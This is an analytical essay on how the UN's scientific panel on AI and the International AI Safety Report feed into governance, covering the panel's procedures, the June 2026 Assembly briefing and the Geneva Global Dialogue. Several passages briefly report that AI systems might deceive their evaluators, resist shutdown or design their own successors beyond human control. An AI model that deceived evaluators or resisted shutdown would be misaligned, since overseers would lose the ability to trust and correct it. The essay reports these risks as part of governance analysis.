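# Formats for linking scientific assessments of AI to governance decisions

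## Scientific assessments, governance decisions and the step between them

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what the existing research on a subject shows, how certain the findings are, where researchers disagree and what is still unknown. The experts weigh published studies against each other and run no new experiments. The United Nations has had a body of this kind for atomic radiation since 1955 and another for climate change since 1988, according to *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025). Governments launched the first international assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) after a summit in 2023.

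Research on jobs shows why it is useful to weigh studies together. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A minister who saw only one of these results could easily base a policy on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) (the "UN Panel") presented both in its *Preliminary Report* and interpreted the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. It found that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market as a whole.

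A governance decision is a choice, by someone with the authority to make it, that changes the rules or resources for building, selling and using AI. A parliament makes one when it passes a law, such as the European Union's law requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A standards committee makes one when it sets a common way of testing a product, and a finance ministry makes one when it funds public computing power or a national testing institute. A company makes one when it sets a safety rule for itself, such as a capability level above which it will not release a model without extra safeguards. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated documents containing such rules in 2025.

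Company rules are unusually important in AI governance. The private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the UN Panel notes that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. An assessment that reaches only governments misses many of the people who make these decisions.

### Why a finding does not decide anything

The *Preliminary Report* found that the companies that build the most capable models also largely design the methods for evaluating their safety, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A legislature could respond by requiring independent testing, a standards body by writing a common test, a treasury by funding an institute to run it, and a company by opening its models to outside evaluators. A government could also accept the finding and do nothing if it thinks the cost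 or the risk to trade secrets is too high. Research can inform each of these options, but choosing between them depends on money, legal powers and values as well as evidence.

Most assessment bodies deliberately avoid making that choice. The UN's radiation committee evaluates sources, exposures and effects, but sets no standards. Velasco and colleagues argue that this separation has protected its authority for nearly seven decades, through periods of serious geopolitical tension, though it also leaves the committee dependent on others to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the committee's work to shape its radiation safety standards, but AI has no equivalent. The UN Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, scattered across companies, countries and international bodies, so a finding about AI has many possible recipients and no obvious first one.

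Timing makes it harder to move from assessment to decision. Both AI assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", which Bengio and colleagues present as a choice between acting early, and perhaps entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data while harm spreads. The dilemma arises from an evidence gap, the delay between an AI system's effects and the research that establishes them. In July 2026 the UN Panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows roughly threefold to eightfold between annual reports.

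Governments also differ in how well they can use a report. One may have a specialist agency to read it, while another has a single overstretched official. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models, according to the UN Panel, which also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

When the *Preliminary Report* came out, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said, "What we do with it is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026). He was right about the division of labour between scientists and everybody else. His remark also illustrates the problem, because it leaves open which office should act and by when.

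### The two main assessments of AI

The older of the two is the *International AI Safety Report*. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the British government then led 28 countries and the European Union in launching it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, observed that the report's founders gave it a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short first mandate. The report has continued past that mandate. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

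Its intended readers are policymakers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila run its secretariat. An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) comments on drafts. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, where developers produced more notable models in 2025 than the rest of the world combined. The writers keep full discretion over the text and make no policy recommendations.

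A broader group of states set up the UN Panel. UN member states committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, a general agreement on digital policy, and the General Assembly did so without a vote on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 experts, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. At their first meeting in March, Guterres said their task was scientific, whereas an earlier UN advisory body on AI had done policy-oriented work (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. In September it issued its first thematic brief, a short paper on one subject published between yearly reports, on loss of control of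 AI (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, but the *Safety Report* and the panel differ in scope. In 2026 the *Safety Report* narrowed its focus to "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, partly to complement the UN's work. The UN Panel covers opportunities as well as risks, from agriculture to children's rights, but the Assembly excluded military uses. The bigger difference for getting findings to decisions is that the *Safety Report* depends on a series of summits, each with a new host, for its political audience, while the UN Panel has a fixed meeting with governments every year.

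### What resolution 79/325 requires

That appointment comes from the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers the Panel and a second new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel must issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue. It may also issue thematic briefs. It must update the General Assembly "up to twice a year", a maximum with no minimum, through an interactive dialogue in which experts brief governments and then take their questions. The Assembly met for a briefing on the Panel on 19 June 2026, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

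The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, civil society and researchers for at most two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Its programme consists of a plenary with a high-level segment for governments, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, pick the main topics and afterwards draft a co-chairs' summary, which participants do not negotiate or vote on. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priority areas. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the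 Dialogue continue.

Nearly all the firm duties here fall on the people who write reports or chair meetings. The Assembly "encourages" UN agencies to consider the Panel's contributions when they help countries build capacity. It does not require governments or companies to reply to a finding, or even to say whether they have read it. Governments might well have failed to reach consensus on a text that included a duty to reply. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution.

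### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Researchers had studied the passage from science to policy long before there was any AI panel, mostly in environmental fields. The usual yardstick comes from a group at Harvard. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, held that information influences decisions only if its users find it good enough on three counts:

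- **Credibility:** the user believes that the information meets scientific standards and comes from a trustworthy source.
- **Relevance**, which they call salience: the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives in time for it.
- **Legitimacy:** the user regards the process as fair, and as having taken their own views and circumstances into account.

All three are perceptions, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Their example of missing relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, which addressed questions that were of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention and was largely ignored by them.

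The group drew on workshops, earlier literature and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries. One of the clearest comparisons concerns the aquifer under the American Great Plains. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers named the questions they wanted answered, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the rate of depletion. Government and university scientists built models to answer them, while a local district manager and an agricultural adviser carried messages between the two sides. This process had run since the 1970s. In parts of Texas, water districts were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no close ties to the scientists and lacked the models they needed to persuade their constituents. Case studies like these cannot show how much the go-betweens mattered compared with the other differences between the two places.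 They also describe neighbours who worked together for decades, a very different arrangement from meeting for two days a year in Geneva.

The three qualities often conflict. When decision-makers help to frame the questions, the answers become more relevant, but the science may look politically influenced and lose credibility. The negotiations over the UN Panel centred on much the same conflict. By Oweke's account, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest channel for guiding the Panel and a larger part in nominating its experts, while countries of the global North firmly opposed any such channel. The opponents largely prevailed. The climate panel has a plenary of governments that helps set its questions and approves its summaries. The UN Panel has no such plenary, which makes it more independent but removes a routine by which governments come to regard the findings as partly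 their own. If this is right, exchanges after publication matter more for AI than for climate, because they have to supply much of the relevance that governments did not build in beforehand.

Cash and colleagues say they have not yet found a formula for the right balance. Their framework is better for explaining why an assessment failed than for deciding what an organiser should do next. Breaking the process from report to decision into steps helps with that.

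### Five links from a finding to a decision

The steps form a chain, and each has its own test.

| Link | What happens | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Experts give a short account of the findings to people who must decide | Those people can state the finding, how sure it is and what remains unknown, in time for a choice they face |
| Questions | The decision-makers question the experts | They learn what the finding means for their own case, the experts learn what they left unanswered, and the answers stay within the evidence |
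| Response | A named body replies to the findings | The reply says what the body accepts and what it will do, or gives reasons for doing nothing |
| Record | Somebody publishes findings and replies together | An outsider can match each reply to a finding, and can see who did not answer |
| Follow-up | Somebody checks at a set date | The promised action has happened or the body explains why not, and the result reaches the next assessment |

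The third link needs the most care, because much of what people say at international meetings sounds like a response. A structured response is a reply by a named body to named findings, in an agreed form and by an agreed date. A minister who tells a plenary that safe AI is a national priority is only making a statement. The same ministry would be giving a structured response, which somebody could check, if it wrote by the end of the year that it accepts the finding about companies designing their own safety tests, will fund an independent testing team, and will not legislate yet because it lacks the staff to enforce a law.

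None of the tests requires decision-makers to take the action the science seems to support. A government may fully understand a finding and still decline to act on it because of cost or because it ranks another aim higher. If success required compliance, a "non-prescriptive" panel would in effect be prescribing policy. A chain could therefore pass every test in the table without changing anything in the world. People ultimately care about changed decisions, but these are very hard to trace to a single report, and the UN Panel says that evidence on whether AI governance instruments work is thin. When a government publishes its reasons for declining, parliaments and the press can at least challenge them.

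Of the steps in the chain, resolution 79/325 provides for the briefing, questions and, in the co-chairs' summary, a record of sorts, but not for the response. Follow-up is loose. The Panel has said that it will take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and is ready to accept new tasks from member states. How much it can do with those outcomes depends on whether anyone has given it a definite answer.

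## How a panel turns its assessment into a briefing

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had only about five months to prepare its first report, from its appointment in February 2026 to the Global Dialogue in July. In that time, it held more than 60 online meetings and met once in person for three days. Maria Ressa, one of its two co-chairs, said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. They called it preliminary because nobody could produce a comprehensive assessment that quickly. The first full report should follow in 2027.

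### Forty authors, one text

Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, explained the procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June, and the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) preserves his account. The members chose seven subjects and set up a working group for each:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
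- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and joined the one where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule and circulated drafts, but had no extra say over the content. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole Panel met online every week.

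The members met in Madrid for three days in April, with less than three months to go. They settled the structure of the report and formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to take urgent decisions. They also agreed on a final sign-off, so that one member's strong objection to a single conclusion would not hold up everything else. No member could veto what the majority wanted to publish, but the report would state any member's disagreement at the end. Each member had time to read the complete text before giving a go or a no-go, and nobody recorded a dissent.

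Panel members had help writing the *Preliminary Report*, which credits three people from the United Nations University with editing and drafting support and lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. The editors answered to the Panel on substance and to their university on administration. Britain had asked in June how panelists and non-panelists divided the drafting, and these credits are only a partial answer.

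Ressa assured the Assembly that any member could refuse to support a formulation and that such dissent "stays visible", but it seems to have stayed visible only inside the Panel. The published text contains no dissenting notes, just a general disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A minister who wants to know how solid a particular claim is therefore can't tell whether any member disagreed with it.

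### What the report contains and how sure it is

The report has 58 pages and 386 numbered references. It opens by defining AI and explaining why it differs from earlier technologies. Eight broad findings follow, then seven chapters that match the working groups, and a list of evidence gaps and next steps. Each chapter starts with a "main takeaway" and continues in bullet points, so that a busy official can stop reading early.

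Boxes describe individual cases. One of the best covers a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints and guided them step by step did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The hints reduced this damage. An education ministry can conclude from the trial that the design of the tool matters more than access to it, without being told what to do.

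The Panel did not grade its findings by certainty. The climate panel, the IPCC, attaches set terms such as "high confidence" to individual statements. The UN Panel used ordinary words instead, and collected what it knows least about in a list of seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains in single tasks add up across an economy
- effects on the labour market
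- help for non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons
- environmental costs
- the global supply chain behind AI
- whether governance instruments work
- long-term effects on individuals and societies

These gaps have different causes, which matters to anyone who might fund research. For the environment, the main problem is the lack of a standard way to measure and report energy, water and waste over a system's whole life. For productivity, forecasters start from different assumptions. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) below 1% over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, in which most of the disagreement remained among respondents who assumed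 the same progress in AI, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it. This is probably the report's most useful statement of uncertainty, because it suggests that a finance ministry will not settle the question by tracking AI capabilities.

The executive summary is less careful than the body of the report. It says automated chemistry laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster, but the body reports more than tenfold higher data throughput, which does not mean that new materials are discovered ten times faster. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The figure in the body is roughly 60% of employment in the United States, in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Neither error overturns a main conclusion, but both make the evidence sound stronger or broader than it is.

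They are also in the summary, which is the part most people will read. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. An official who works in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish has no full text in that language to check the summary against. Somebody should have compared every sentence of the summary with the paragraph it is based on, which would have taken perhaps a day.

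### Who has the last word

Letting the experts settle the text alone, as the UN Panel did, is fast and prevents governments from softening sentences about their own companies. But it also means that no government has to study the text before it is published. South Korea asked in June to see the report ahead of the Global Dialogue, and Pakistan wanted early notice of its scope so that governments could prepare. The Panel published on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the text leaves open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

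Governments can nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The advisers comment on drafts but cannot insist on changes, and their involvement does not mean that their governments have agreed to anything in the report. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, part of its national science agency, for the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. A government that nominates an adviser has at least one person who knows the text before publication and can explain it at home. Most UN member states nominated nobody and so have no such person.

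This method has produced a much longer document, the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts contributed to the first edition (2025). The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has 220 pages and 1,451 references, nearly four times as many of each as the UN Panel's report. It came out on 3 February, about two weeks before the AI summit in India. A shorter "Key Update" on advances in capabilities appeared in October 2025, between the first two editions.

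The two AI assessments do not independently confirm each other. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the UN Panel, and Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the Report's synthesis of impacts and risks. Where both describe the same danger, they may be drawing on the same evidence.

The IPCC goes furthest in involving governments. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegations approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend to make sure that each sentence stays true to the underlying chapters. Approving a sentence requires delegates to understand it, and makes it hard for their government to dismiss it later as the opinion of outsiders. But a delegation can hold out for weaker wording. Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC summary as a reason for keeping science and policy apart, and said that people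 who had seen such processes had advised the UN Panel to do so.

He has a point, though he was defending his own panel's design. Line-by-line approval would be risky for AI because the most powerful firms are in so few countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and a sentence on the dangers of concentrated power might be cut if every delegation had to agree to it. Speed is a weaker objection, because governments would have to approve only a few pages and could do so without slowing the research behind them. As a compromise, a panel could show governments the draft summary a few weeks early, invite written comments and publish these with the authors' replies. The experts would still decide, but governments would have read the text and outsiders could see which changes each government had wanted.

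### The floor and the ceiling

Ressa warned the Assembly that governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move toward middle positions, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. At the launch, she called the report the minimum that all the members agreed on.

The report's treatment of self-improving AI supports her. It has only a few lines on the subject: AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this feedback loop to speed up progress and make control harder. Bengio went much further in person. On 1 July he explained how AI systems as good as the best human researchers might design their own successors, each better than the last. He said some people in the companies thought this could be as close as 18 months or two years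 away. He described himself as agnostic about the timing, but warned that the world was not ready.

Still, the image of a floor is misleading, because consensus weakens claims about benefits as well as dangers. If a contested danger needs extra evidence to get into the text, so does a contested benefit, and the report should then be a floor for both. This matters because, by Ressa's own account, members from the global South pushed hard for attention to opportunities.

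Not every member had to agree with every sentence. Bengio said that the members sometimes kept to points on which there was "a sufficient majority", and the disclaimer says much the same. Some passages, such as the claim about tenfold faster discovery, may therefore go beyond what the most cautious members would have written on their own.

Mild wording in a consensus report is therefore weak evidence that a risk is small. With severe risks, the spread of expert opinion can matter more than its middle, just as an engineer designing a dam cares about the worst floods and not the average one. The report gives this spread for economic growth but not for the likelihood of loss of control, though it describes how AI systems might deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown. Half a page of minority views, from both optimists and pessimists, would have shown how wide the range is. The Panel had a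 procedure for recording dissent, but used it to defuse disagreement rather than to inform readers.

### Should a scientific panel recommend anything?

On 19 June, when the report was almost ready, Uruguay asked on behalf of the G77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The group wanted to know how its members could access technology, infrastructure and predictable financing, and deal with barriers such as intellectual property. It argued that developing countries need impartial scientific guidance to close gaps in capacity and write their own policies. China and the Philippines each repeated the request for recommendations on their own behalf.

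A ministry with three technical specialists gains little from reading that AI capacity is "multidimensional", because it has to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on computing power, training or a team that tests AI systems. Algeria raised almost the same question when it asked where countries with limited resources should focus their efforts.

India belongs to the G77 and endorsed the group's statement, but it warned the Panel against "policy prescription". It argued that the Panel's credibility depends on objective assessment, and that the resolution reflects a carefully negotiated balance between states with different priorities. If the Panel stepped outside its mandate, governments might lose confidence in it. Switzerland added that the Panel should not replace negotiations between governments.

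The co-chairs sided with India and declined to recommend anything. Bengio argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. He said a panel that recommended policies would quickly become politicised and would find it harder to stick to the evidence. Ressa thought the lack of recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent years explaining the problem without result. Bengio replied that scientists, including Ressa and himself, remain free to argue for policies outside the Panel.

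The Panel did not separate findings from recommendations as cleanly as the co-chairs suggested. The *Preliminary Report* asserts that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems the "most urgent governance shift required", and concludes that AI agents, which act with little human supervision, are a change that "demands action". These are effectively recommendations, but they lack the details that would make them useful, such as who should act, what it would cost and what the alternatives are. The Panel therefore takes on some of the political risk that worried India while giving the G77 little it can use.

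Another part of the same report does this better, with a table comparing four ways of releasing an AI model, from fully proprietary to fully open development. For each, the table shows how much control outsiders gain and how far the developer can still prevent misuse. A government that wants local control can see what it would give up in safety, without the Panel telling it which to prefer. Health researchers have long presented options this way in their evidence briefs.

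The Panel could treat several of the G77's concerns this way, for example by comparing ways to build a national testing team or to improve AI in neglected languages. But some questions are about who bears the cost, such as how much rich countries should pay for poorer ones or whether companies should share patented technology, and the Panel cannot answer these by reviewing studies. Listing options would also help the Panel convey that a finding clearly calls for action without overstepping its mandate, a problem that the EU and Britain both raised. Bengio replied to the EU that the members had kept this boundary in mind throughout their work, but he did not give a method for doing so.

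### Briefs between the annual reports

The figures in the preliminary report run only to May 2026, and some were soon out of date. The report gives 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions. In November, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% with tools. The EU had asked in June how the Panel would keep up between annual reports. The co-chairs pointed to the thematic briefs, which the Panel can produce without waiting for a government to request them.

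Governments can still make suggestions, and the EU proposed nine subjects:

- recent developments in AI
- the environment
- human rights due diligence
- education
- labour markets
- children
- cybersecurity
- malicious use by non-state actors
- AI's contribution to development and well-being

The Panel's plans overlapped with these on the environment and child safety. It also wanted to examine how well governance instruments work, and to look at AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets.

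The first brief, in September, dealt with loss of control, which was on neither list. The topic does fit Bengio's remark to the Assembly in June that the preliminary report touched on self-improving AI only very briefly and that the subject deserved more. The Panel seems to have followed its own judgement of what was urgent. That is a sensible use of its independence, since governments may not ask about a danger they have not yet noticed. But a brief that nobody has requested may also arrive when no decision is pending. The Panel could reduce that risk by naming, in each brief, the kinds of decision it is relevant to.

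The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to choose its themes and run consultations beforehand. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Panel's work to guide both. Briefs can influence which subjects governments discuss only if they appear before the co-chairs settle the programme. After that, they can only inform discussion of the subjects already chosen.

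## Question-and-answer sessions between scientists and governments

Governments questioned the UN Panel's co-chairs in New York on 19 June 2026, but they did not yet have the Panel's report, which came out twelve days later. In Geneva on 6 July, they had the report but no time to ask questions about it.

### New York: 55 questions and 28 minutes of answers

Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, opened the June session by encouraging delegates to ask "difficult questions". Groups of states could speak for five minutes and single states for three, after which their microphones cut off automatically. There was no list of speakers, so delegates pressed a button to request the floor. Baerbock had planned to leave the answers to the end, but the co-chairs answered once after eleven statements and again at the close.

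The United Nations transcript, which is machine-generated and contains errors, has 35 statements: four from groups, 30 from single states and one from the Holy See. Only 19 of these speakers asked the co-chairs a question. The others welcomed the Panel, told it what to prioritise or described their own policies. The Caribbean Community, for example, spent much of its time on a regional AI roadmap, a task force and a forthcoming forum.

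The 19 speakers asked about 55 questions, if each part of a compound question counts separately. Nearly half came from the G77 and China, the EU and Britain. Statements took about 107 minutes and answers took 28, or half a minute per question. On a generous count, a third of the questions received a direct answer.

| Subject | Who asked | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the report would contain recommendations | G77 and China | No |
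| How the Panel handles disagreement | EU, Britain | An account of its sign-off procedure |
| Conflicts of interest | EU | Members update their disclosures, and the Panel restricts access to its meetings and documents |
| The most urgent or underrated risks | Poland, Latvia | Bengio's opinion that countries fail to prepare for different speeds of progress |
| The most important question science has not answered | Indonesia | How to make sure that AI systems follow instructions |
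| Child safety | Luxembourg | A short list of what the report covers |
| Overlap with the *International AI Safety Report* | Britain | The Panel relied on it as a source |
| How to include African data and expertise | Uganda | A general promise to engage with every region |
| Financing, technology transfer and intellectual property | G77 and China | None |
| Where countries with few resources should focus | Algeria | None |
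| Whether the report covers people with disabilities | United Arab Emirates | None |
| Whether the Panel would publish its methodology | Britain | None |

The co-chairs did not say that money and technology transfer were not for them to settle, though this would have taken only a sentence. They also did not answer the United Arab Emirates' question, which needed only a yes or a no. The format is the most likely reason. In the second round, the co-chairs listened to 24 statements in a row and then had about twelve minutes to respond to whatever they chose. Nobody went through the questions one by one, and no delegation spoke again to point out that its question had not been answered.

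The time limits were also hardest on speakers who left their questions to the end. Algeria announced two questions, but its microphone was cut off after the first. Nepal described its policy positions at length and ran out of time while asking its only question, about moving AI infrastructure to renewable energy. Requiring delegates to begin with their questions would have helped, with no downside.

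The best answers show why the format is still worth having. Russia had asked how to ensure human oversight of AI systems that help build their successors, and several other delegations had raised autonomy. Bengio explained that a system can automate someone's work efficiently only if nobody has to check it every five minutes. The autonomy that raises productivity therefore also weakens human control, and scientists do not yet know how to guarantee that such systems will follow instructions. That answer could have helped both a labour ministry interested in productivity and a security ministry worried about losing control of AI.

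Bengio added that governments deciding whether to act early or wait for evidence should consider how much is at stake in each case. This is close to policy advice, but it leaves the choice to them.

The session took place in mid-June, before delegates had seen the report, which limited what anyone could learn. Delegates could not ask about specific figures or arguments, so many asked about procedure. When the EU asked for the main conclusions, the co-chairs mostly told governments to wait for the report. "Stay tuned, read it," said Ressa. Baerbock had also wanted the Panel to hear governments' views, but by then the text was almost finished. If the session had been held in April, governments might still have influenced which questions the Panel tried to answer. In mid-July, they could have asked about the Panel's answers.

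Baerbock invited delegations to send further questions in writing, and the EU had already promised a more detailed list. She said the co-chairs would report back after Geneva. She did not set a date or say whether the answers would be public.

### Geneva: nine presentations and no questions

The organisers of the first Global Dialogue originally planned some discussion of the report. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* scheduled the Panel's hour for the end of the first morning, after the ministers' first statements. The co-chairs would introduce the report, and then other Panel members, governments and stakeholders would offer "brief reflections".

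The final programme improved the order by putting the Panel first, so that ministers would hear the findings before they spoke, but it dropped the discussion. In the United Nations timetable, the Panel's hour went entirely to presentations by the two co-chairs and one member from each of the seven working groups. The transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, contains no question from a government. Ressa told the ministers to "argue with the evidence", but the programme gave them no chance to do so with the Panel.

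In one presentation, Ressa described machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software had translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and a patient's intravenous "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Anna Korhonen, speaking for the group on culture and child safety, said that at least 1,000 languages that AI does not yet serve already have the foundations they need for it. A minister from a country with several small languages would surely have wanted to know which languages these were, what was still missing and what it would cost.

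Instead, 29 government statements followed that morning, from single countries and two groups. About five mentioned the report. Algeria took note of it with appreciation. Luxembourg's prime minister called it useful and cited it on protecting children. Lesotho cited the point that AI's effects depend on policy choices as well as on the technology, and Spain repeated the Panel's warnings about speed and risk. Uruguay, on behalf of the G77 and China, used the report most, though its microphone went off before it had finished the last of its four priorities. It argued that the report confirmed what developing countries had long said about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise, and that the next step must be lasting support for building capacity.

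None of the 29 named a finding and said what new step their government would take because of it. Most described national strategies, laws and investments. Kazakhstan's minister, for example, reported that 92% of its public services were online. The hour of findings therefore had little visible effect on the two hours that followed, though a speech is poor evidence of what a government has read. The report had been out for only five days, and a minister's speech usually has to pass through several offices first. More than 60 ministers came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, an article by a civil society project on digital policy. Ministers who travel to speak for three minutes will probably use the time to present their own countries.

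The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcript shows that the plenary continued on the second day with the next name on the same list. Germany's minister began speaking about 29 hours after the Panel had started its presentation. Countries that had not spoken could email their statements.

The only direct challenge to a finding that morning came from someone outside government, a speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, during the short stakeholder segment after the ministers' statements. He agreed with the report that access to AI does not guarantee benefits, but thought it had neglected ownership. He asked what obligations funders and vendors should have to keep a health ministry's AI system running after a grant ends. The chair thanked him and moved on to a round table.

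Four thematic sessions offered another way to use the Panel. Under the draft programme, a government and a stakeholder would co-chair each session, and Panel members or other experts could open it with a few remarks. A moderated discussion would follow, then comments from governments and stakeholders. In the United Nations programme for the first session, people who wanted to comment still had to sign up beforehand, which keeps order but encourages them to arrive with a finished text. The sessions also ran in parallel pairs, so a one-person delegation could attend only two of the four, and not both the AI safety and human rights sessions.

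### Why 163 delegations cannot all have a turn

The main problem in Geneva was a shortage of time for government statements, which better chairing would not have solved. If each of the United Nations' 163 country delegations speaks for three minutes, the statements take a little over eight hours. The timetable had three and a half hours for them across the two days, enough for 70 delegations if nobody paused, overran or needed an introduction.

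Replacing the speeches with questions would be of limited help. A one-minute question and a one-minute answer for every delegation would still take almost five and a half hours, and the Dialogue may last only two days. Because a plenary has time for conversations with only some countries, the UN's respect for the equality of states pushes it toward giving every country a speech.

If the Panel had presented for 20 minutes of its hour in Geneva, there would have been time for 13 exchanges, each with a one-minute question and a two-minute answer. Regional groups could have divided these among themselves, but asking questions through groups also has drawbacks. The G77's statement in June contained about eight questions, because a bloc of more than 130 countries finds it easier to add a question than to leave one out. India also took a different position from its own group on whether the Panel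 should make recommendations.

Countries could submit questions in writing a week ahead. The chairs would merge duplicates, choose the questions that would benefit from live discussion and send the rest to the Panel for a written reply. The chairs could use this power to suppress an awkward question, but publishing the complete list of submitted questions would make that harder.

### How the climate treaty questioned its scientists

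Climate negotiators have tried a much more thorough format called the Structured Expert Dialogue, a series of meetings in which governments could question scientists. In 2010, the parties to the UN climate convention agreed to keep global warming below 2°C. They also agreed to review by 2015 whether this goal was strict enough, and to consider a limit of 1.5°C, which small island states wanted. They created the dialogue in 2012 as part of that review.

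The structured expert dialogue covered two subjects, whether the 2°C goal was adequate and how much progress countries were making toward it. Its two co-facilitators, the Swiss ecologist Andreas Fischlin and the Chinese economist Zou Ji, came from a developed and a developing country. It held four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, the last in two parts. As each volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment came out during this period, its authors presented it to the delegates and took questions. In all, more than 70 experts took part. The co-facilitators published a summary of each session so that delegates could return to a point at the next one.

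The co-facilitators wrote the final report themselves, and governments did not have to approve its wording. They published it in May 2015, seven months before the Paris climate conference. They rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, and argued that governments should treat 2°C as an upper limit to defend. They acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", but still advised keeping warming as low as possible. Governments tried to agree on conclusions from the report in Bonn that June, but failed and postponed the matter to Paris.

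In December, the Paris Agreement set the goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. A separate decision at the same conference took note of the dialogue's report and repeated the goal. This is about the closest documented link between an exchange of scientists and governments and a major international decision.

It is harder to say how much the dialogue contributed. Tschakert, an IPCC author who took part in the December 2014 session in Lima, described it in *1.5°C or 2°C* (2015). She reported that the discussion converged on the view that 2°C was an inadequate limit, given the damage already visible and the unequal vulnerability of countries. Her account supports the idea that the exchange changed what informed delegates considered safe, but she wrote it before the Paris conference and was one of the scientists involved.

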